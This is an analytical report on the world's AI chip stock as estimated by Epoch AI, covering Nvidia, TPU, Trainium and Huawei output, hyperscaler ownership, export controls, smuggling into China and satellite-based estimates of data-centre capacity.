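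The mix of TPU models affects estimates of computing power even more than the price does. For $12 billion, Google could buy about 2.9 million of the v6e, a cheaper model, or 2 million of the older v5p. The v6e chips would provide 2.7 million H100e of computing power, and the v5p chips 0.9 million. Google doesn't disclose the mix, so Epoch AI estimates it from launch dates and conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google switches to new models faster than it had assumed. This raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

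The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips have been the weakest part of the data. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and noted in its dataset that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed".

Epoch AI had estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips from two large Amazon sites that serve Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and company statements suggested that the sites held about a million of the chips. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were there and what share of all Trainium2s Anthropic used. One version of the calculation gave a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. If the estimate for the two sites was right, they held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2s, close to the most that Epoch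 AI's assumptions allowed.

Epoch AI now uses Amazon's own number. Its earlier estimate was nearly 80% too high, but the excess of about 740,000 H100e had added only about 4% to the world total. Trainium will be harder to estimate in 2026 because its successor, Trainium3, went on general sale in December 2025, and Epoch AI had no model for that chip when it made the correction.

AMD, Nvidia's main direct competitor, said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it doesn't give regular figures. Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates for Huawei. It leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

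Most of Epoch AI's estimates for a particular chip and quarter could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. The world total should be more accurate, because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it and errors for different chips partly cancel out.

### Sales in 2026

If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, in line with the recent trend, the world total will reach roughly 45–55 million H100e by the end of the year. A delay of a few months in delivering new chips could lower that total by several million.

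TPU shipments have been growing faster than the market as a whole. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer TPUs were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for all of 2024 add up to about 730,000 H100e of TPUs.

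Broadcom's business no longer depends on Google alone. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the new TPU 8i performs at least as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but he was promoting the TPU, which competes with Vera Rubin.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI divides its total chip count among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That would be about 14 million H100e. Google had the most of any company, at roughly 5 million H100e, mostly in TPUs. In a single quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e, or 40% of the computing power Google had owned nine months earlier.

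The remaining 29%, or about 6 million H100e, belonged to Chinese companies, xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many others. A significant minority of the world's chips are categorized as "Other" because public evidence doesn't show who bought them.

The ranking of owners is often more reliable than the amounts. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated the holdings of every company that buys from Nvidia. The ranges for two companies can therefore overlap even when it's fairly clear which one has more. The shares are least certain for the early years, and Epoch AI has little evidence of how many Nvidia chips most hyperscalers bought before 2024.

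Epoch AI defines ownership broadly. It counts a chip as a company's own if the company mainly controls it, even if outside investors hold part of the data centre or a lender can seize the chips after a default. Hyperscalers also use chips they don't own. Meta has signed contracts to rent computing capacity from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers.

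The hyperscalers' share could start to fall if AI developers buy more of their own chips. Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and in June it closed the first $35 billion for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project. Ownership of the chips in such a project depends on the contract, and the owner may be neither the developer nor a hyperscaler.

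Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, by location, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The US share is almost the same as the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, since hyperscalers also build data centres abroad and many other companies have chips in the United States.

### Why estimates of growth have come down

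Epoch AI previously estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3 times a year. In October 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) put growth at 2.5 times a year. If sustained for three years, the earlier rate would multiply capacity by about 36 and the newer one by about 16. But the two figures cover different periods and don't measure quite the same thing.

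The older figure was for the total capacity available and covered the years since 2022, so it included the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to sales of about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, nearly six times as much. H100s made up almost 80% of the later figure. Nvidia had just begun selling them in late 2022, and each had about as much computing power as three of the A100s they replaced. The true increase was probably a little smaller, because Epoch AI's coverage of TPUs begins in the last quarter of 2023 and the 2022 figure leaves them out.

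The newer figure starts in 2024, after that rush, and measures new sales. Growth in new sales slows before growth in the total does. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025, while the total tripled. In the year to mid-2026 the total grew 2.6-fold, so the two rates are now nearly the same.

Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence for this is not statistically significant. The market was also between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of its July 2026 quarter, so data for the following year should show the trend more clearly.

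### Spending and performance per dollar

Computing capacity grows because companies spend more on chips and because each dollar buys more. Growth of 2.5 times a year is about what would result if spending rose by 70% a year and performance per dollar by 49%:

1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5.

The spending figure is consistent with Nvidia's accounts. Its data-centre revenue rose by 68% in fiscal 2026, although this includes networking equipment. The 49% improvement in performance per dollar is more surprising, since an earlier Epoch AI estimate was nearer 30% a year. With a 30% improvement, the same growth in spending would increase capacity only 2.2-fold.

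Epoch AI's prices for individual chips help to explain the difference:

| Chip | Average price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |

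The A100 was Nvidia's main AI chip for most of 2022, and the GB300 arrived in mid-2025. Over those three years the price of an H100-equivalent (H100e) fell from $38,000 to $17,000. Computing power per dollar therefore rose by about 30% a year, which agrees with the older estimate. The faster improvement since 2024 probably has two causes. Nvidia's customers switched from Hopper to Blackwell mostly within a single year, so most of a generation's improvement came in that year. TPUs, which are much cheaper for the same rated speed, have also become a larger part of the market.

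The second cause exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU but also pays its own engineers to design it, whereas Nvidia's price covers design and leaves a gross margin of around 75%. So when Google uses a TPU instead of buying from Nvidia, its recorded spending on chips falls by more than its real costs do.

Based on the same prices, an Ascend 910C costs Chinese companies roughly 50% more than a GB300 for the same rated speed, and an H20 costs them nearly five times as much. If they paid 50% more for all their equipment, the extra cost would exceed their savings from cheaper buildings in China. However, the Ascend's price and speed are uncertain, and the H20's rated speed understates its performance at inference because it has fast memory.

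### What limits supply

An accelerator combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes the processors with its most advanced methods, many at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. Advanced packaging then places the processor and memory side by side on a common base, close enough to exchange data very quickly. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging is enough to delay finished chips, even if the other two are plentiful.

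Memory has become harder to supply partly because each chip needs more of it. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200 before it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and an H200 has 141, so the memory for a million H100s is enough for only about 570,000 H200s. The H100 and H200 have similar processors and count as one H100e each, so if memory is the scarcest part, Nvidia can make a better chip and still sell fewer H100e.

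These shortages affect Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD because all four draw on the same supplies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components therefore estimates how much of the world's advanced wafers, memory and packaging each company uses. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip can avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but it must still compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

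Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000–40,000. Nvidia could therefore pay its suppliers considerably more for extra parts and still make a profit. But higher spending alone can't remove the supply limits quickly, because new factories for chips and memory take years to build.

### Capacity for running agents

Li found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. For every 100 units of each at the start, the world added 360 units of agent capacity and 160 units of 8-bit capacity. Each H100e added during the year therefore provided about 2.25 times as much capacity for running agents as the average H100e already in use.

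Much of the difference probably came from Blackwell, which has more and faster memory than Hopper. Nvidia also sells most Blackwells in racks of 72 linked GPUs, whereas a typical H100 server has eight. Blackwell provided about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of its compute revenue in the next quarter. By October, the B300, which has more memory, made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales.

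A GB300 has roughly ten times as much agent capacity per H100e as an H100. The 2.25-fold difference is smaller because Blackwells were already in use at the start of the year, and many of the chips added later were TPUs and other models with different strengths.

Li expects this growth to slow, because part of it came from the move to 72-GPU racks, a gain companies get only once for each part of their fleet they replace. Epoch AI finds that AI use, measured in tokens, is already growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. It thinks a shortage is likely soon if this continues, especially for agents, and expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones.

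## How many advanced chips reach China

Chinese companies get advanced chips by importing them legally, buying chips designed in China, buying smuggled chips, and renting chips located in other countries. Nvidia's published revenue gives a fairly good measure of recent legal imports. Estimates of Chinese production and smuggling depend much more on assumptions, and renting is the hardest to measure.

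### US export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, identifies two weaknesses in this first rule. BIS underestimated what Chinese developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips, and it relied too heavily on limiting the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering the H800, a version of the H100 weakened to stay within the limits.

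The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It also added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

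The policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July the US government agreed to allow sales again, but the Chinese government then restricted imports. In December President Trump announced that he would approve sales of the H200. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

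BIS put that decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so for an H100 it is

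1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The limit is about 1.3 times that, which allows the H200 but excludes Nvidia's main Blackwell chips. Sellers must also show that US customers won't wait longer for their orders, and that they will ship no more than half as many of a chip to China as to US users. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

In November 2026 BIS began to restrict Chinese companies' use of US chips in data centres outside China, which had been mostly legal until then.

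### Legal imports

Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million GPUs to China in 2024, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts their combined computing power at about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That was about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate is consistent with an average price of $12,000, at which $18 billion buys 1.5 million H20s. At 0.15 H100e each, those chips provide 225,000 H100e.

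The H200 has added little to China's supply of advanced chips so far. By July 2026 the US government had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, DIGITIMES). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

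Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s. The true number is lower if Nvidia charged more or if the revenue includes whole servers.

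EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in mid-November. At the same price they would have cost $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia reported. Unless Nvidia recorded most of those sales under another country, the estimate looks far too high. In any case, few of the chips were reaching buyers on the mainland. EconoTimes also found a university procurement notice from October that listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, 2.6 times the usual price.

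The January rule would have allowed far more. The think tank IFP estimated that up to one million chips could qualify, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in 2026. That comparison uses a low estimate of Chinese production, about 250,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei, a million H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei's own output. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales appear to have been about 3% of that number.

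### Chips designed in China

Huawei designs most of China's own AI chips, and Epoch AI compared its output with Nvidia's in a September 2026 report:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's figure as a multiple of Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's. It rises to 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei.

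Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 have risen. The US Commerce Department expected all of China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected Huawei alone to make 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme case, but that is now Epoch AI's central estimate. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026, its output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in the first year and 4% in the second.

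Many of these chips are Chinese in design but contain foreign parts. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei obtained them illicitly through intermediaries. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, so this was enough for up to 1.5 million 910Cs. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so if Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and a fifth of its chips failed during packaging, it would have enough HBM for about a million working 910Cs.

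Huawei had used much of that stockpile by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. It estimates Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory can supply:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
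| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of the chips have no HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but can read it only half as fast. Huawei intends it for processing a user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer. The number of 910Cs is less certain than the table suggests, because Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and it calls that part of its estimate highly speculative.

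If Huawei could use only chips with Chinese HBM, it would produce about 120,000 H100e in 2026, and Nvidia's lead would be nearly 200-fold. Epoch AI breaks this down into two parts. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips perform 2.7 times as many operations for each gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200.

By 2028 the first factor should shrink to about 11, because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by then, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But the second factor grows to about nine as Nvidia introduces faster chips, so the gap would still be about 100-fold. Huawei would make the equivalent of around one million H100s a year, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

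Smuggled HBM could raise that number considerably. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei spends more than $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply. It would then make 11 million H100e, still only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100e in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

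Huawei does better in these comparisons if they measure memory speed instead of arithmetic. By that measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Huawei could also make more chips like the 950PR, and new kinds of model might need less memory speed, though such models would help Nvidia too.

Among other Chinese companies, Cambricon shipped about 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, measured by computing power. If that share holds in 2026, China will make about 1.1 million H100e in total that year.

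Chinese production now matters more than legal imports. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, together equal to about 570,000 H100e, more than twice the H20 total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

### Huawei's roadmap and its large linked systems

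Huawei plans to release a new Ascend chip every year, but the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, is slower at arithmetic than the earlier 910C. Its 8-bit speed is about half that of an H100, compared with 77% for the 910C. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now has to make most of the dies that TSMC used to make. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and in 2025 fewer than half of SMIC's most advanced chips reportedly worked, compared with about 90% of TSMC's. State support helps cover the cost.

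Huawei then intends to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the fourfold gain would therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both make defects more costly. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will come close to the performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

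Nvidia will have released faster chips by then. Its B300 is already almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use for inference. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, and McGuire reached nearly the same figure from the two companies' published plans.

For the longer term, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking one logic die on top of another. Huawei reports that this increased transistor density in a phone chip by 54%. Stacking is much harder for AI chips because both dies have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of small phone dies work, so about half of two-die stacks do. With the same density of defects, 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 1% of stacks. Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip for the first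 time in 2030, while Nvidia is expected to ship stacked logic in 2028.

The best argument that Huawei is closer to Nvidia than these numbers suggest is that it links more chips into each system. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, with a combined rating of about 296 H100 equivalents, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 GB300s. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100 equivalents.

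Many recent models suit this approach because they are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model more total memory, and each chip stores less. Most messages between the chips are tiny, so slower links matter less.

In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can communicate with one another at full speed at the same time, but in a SuperPoD, distant chips share connections that can become congested. The software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well this works. A larger system also needs more switches, optical parts and electricity, and has more parts that can fail. Linking chips doesn't increase the total supply either. All of Huawei's estimated output for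 2026 would fill about 183 SuperPoDs and amount to 880,000 H100e.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham modelled the chips in use and estimate that a GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training, which requires more arithmetic and constant exchange of results between chips. The ratio of their rated performance is about five to one. If the modelled ratios held for everything the two companies make, Nvidia's 25-fold lead would be about 15-fold for inference and 40- to 50-fold for training. The inference figure probably understates Nvidia's lead, because half of Huawei's chips have the slower memory.

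Chinese developers have had mixed results training models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find plausible. But DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. It should improve as more Chinese developers use it and report problems, and the export controls give them a reason to use it.

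### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company outside China and then ship them to China. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so buyers and brokers there can operate fairly openly. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

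Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many advanced chips are smuggled into China. One counts chips diverted from the legal supply chain, and the other counts chips on sale in China. The two should roughly match, because almost every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold.

Epoch AI listed the cases of chip diversion in US indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e. The other is based on a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100e.

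Neither case proves that all of those chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the total went there. Epoch AI therefore discounts each case according to the strength of its evidence, then divides by the share of all smuggling that it thinks has been detected. It chose a median of about 25% for that share, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

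The detection rate matters more than anything else in the calculation. A total of 530,000 H100e with 25% detected implies that about 130,000 H100e remained after the discounts. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives nearly the whole published range:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 |
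| 80% | 166,000 |

Chip smugglers are probably caught more often than drug smugglers, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through invoices. But there is little evidence on whether the share caught is closer to 15% or 50%.

Epoch AI estimates the number of resold chips by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, some with dozens of chips and others with orders for thousands. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for that year, and generally about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The resulting estimate is the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

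The two medians agree, which is encouraging, but the estimates aren't fully independent because they share some cases. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from the two distributions, which narrows the range and raises the median. This is why the combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate, even though Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate.

Earlier estimates were lower but well within this range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) which argues that smuggling seriously undermines the controls, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.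 The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

Trade records provide better independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the servers may have held no AI chips, and some may be the ones missing from Megaspeed. But if most of the gap is real, smugglers moved more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate through Malaysia alone.

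Smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The H20 ban explains part of the increase. The Financial Times found that traders sold more than $1 billion of banned chips in China in the three months after the H20 ban began. It is unclear whether the growth continued in 2026, because US authorities broke up several large operations and legal sales briefly resumed.

### Renting chips abroad

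Before November 2026, BIS's default was to refuse a Chinese company a licence to own advanced US chips in another country, but the company could usually rent them from a cloud provider. McGuire knew of no large AI cluster outside China owned by a Chinese company. Remote access had become "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

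Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only hardware that physically enters China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips are also hard to identify in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, which counts chips by owner. One per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100e, nearly as much computing power as all the H20s that China had imported. If Chinese companies rented that much, they would have had about a tenth more computing power than the chips in China alone provided.

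The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies getting around the existing controls through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s, or just over four racks of GB300s, provide that much. A small Chinese customer can still rent what it needs, but a developer cannot train a large model on so few chips. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's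 work between them.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may lose access to further US chips. BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, which could also make smuggling through Malaysia harder. How much computing power Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants. By early December, BIS had only just begun to apply the rule.

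### National shares from customs records

Customs records can help estimate where chips end up without knowing who bought them. Epoch AI used them to estimate shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz combined the records with estimates of domestic production, so the Chinese share includes chips made in China.

Most countries publish customs data under broad product codes that mix AI hardware with other goods (Federal Reserve staff, 2026). A code for servers can cover both a rack of Blackwell chips and an ordinary web server, so analysts must tell them apart by price and other clues. Smugglers may also describe their goods falsely. But a Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring a chip that the United States has banned, which may be why servers appear in China's records and not in Malaysia's.

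The 10% can be checked against the other estimates. The alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.1 million H100e, between 5 and 6% of the world's 20 million. Adding the smuggled chips gives

1.1 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.8 million H100e,

or about 9% of the world total. With the low estimate for smuggling the share is 7%, and with the high one it is nearly 14%. The customs figure fits well, and it would be hard to explain if hardly any chips had been smuggled. It is only a rough check, however, because the two calculations cover different periods and both rely on Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese production.

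China's share of the world total probably fell during 2026. Chinese companies were on course to make about 1.1 million H100e, and licensed H200s added perhaps 100,000. If smugglers brought in another 500,000, about as many as in 2025, China would have roughly 3.5 million H100e by the end of the year. The world total should reach 45–55 million, so China would have about 7% of it.

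## What inspection of individual data centres shows

Analysts can also estimate computing power site by site from satellite images, because the cooling equipment of a large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

### How analysts estimate a site's capacity

Analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and permits. In satellite images they look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. A series of images shows when builders cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling units.

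Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

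where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling for seven towers with two fans each. A permit listed a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

US operators also need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these permits state the number and size of the generators. Backup generators often match a site's peak demand, but at the largest new sites they increasingly fall short of it. If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI calculates the site's power by multiplying that number by the power each chip needs, which is more reliable than measuring fans. Usually it has to estimate the number of chips from the site's power instead, and it infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

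In theory, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the prediction was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same data. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 500 MW probably has between 360 and 700 MW. Its estimates of computing power are less certain, because it may be wrong about which chips a site uses.

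Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. SemiAnalysis also tracks sites by satellite but sells its results, which sometimes differ from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI expected Anthropic's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

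### The largest sites in operation

| Site and main users | Date of estimate | H100e | IT power, MW | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor) | August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 2, later estimate | late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
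| Huawei Horinger | November 2026 | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |

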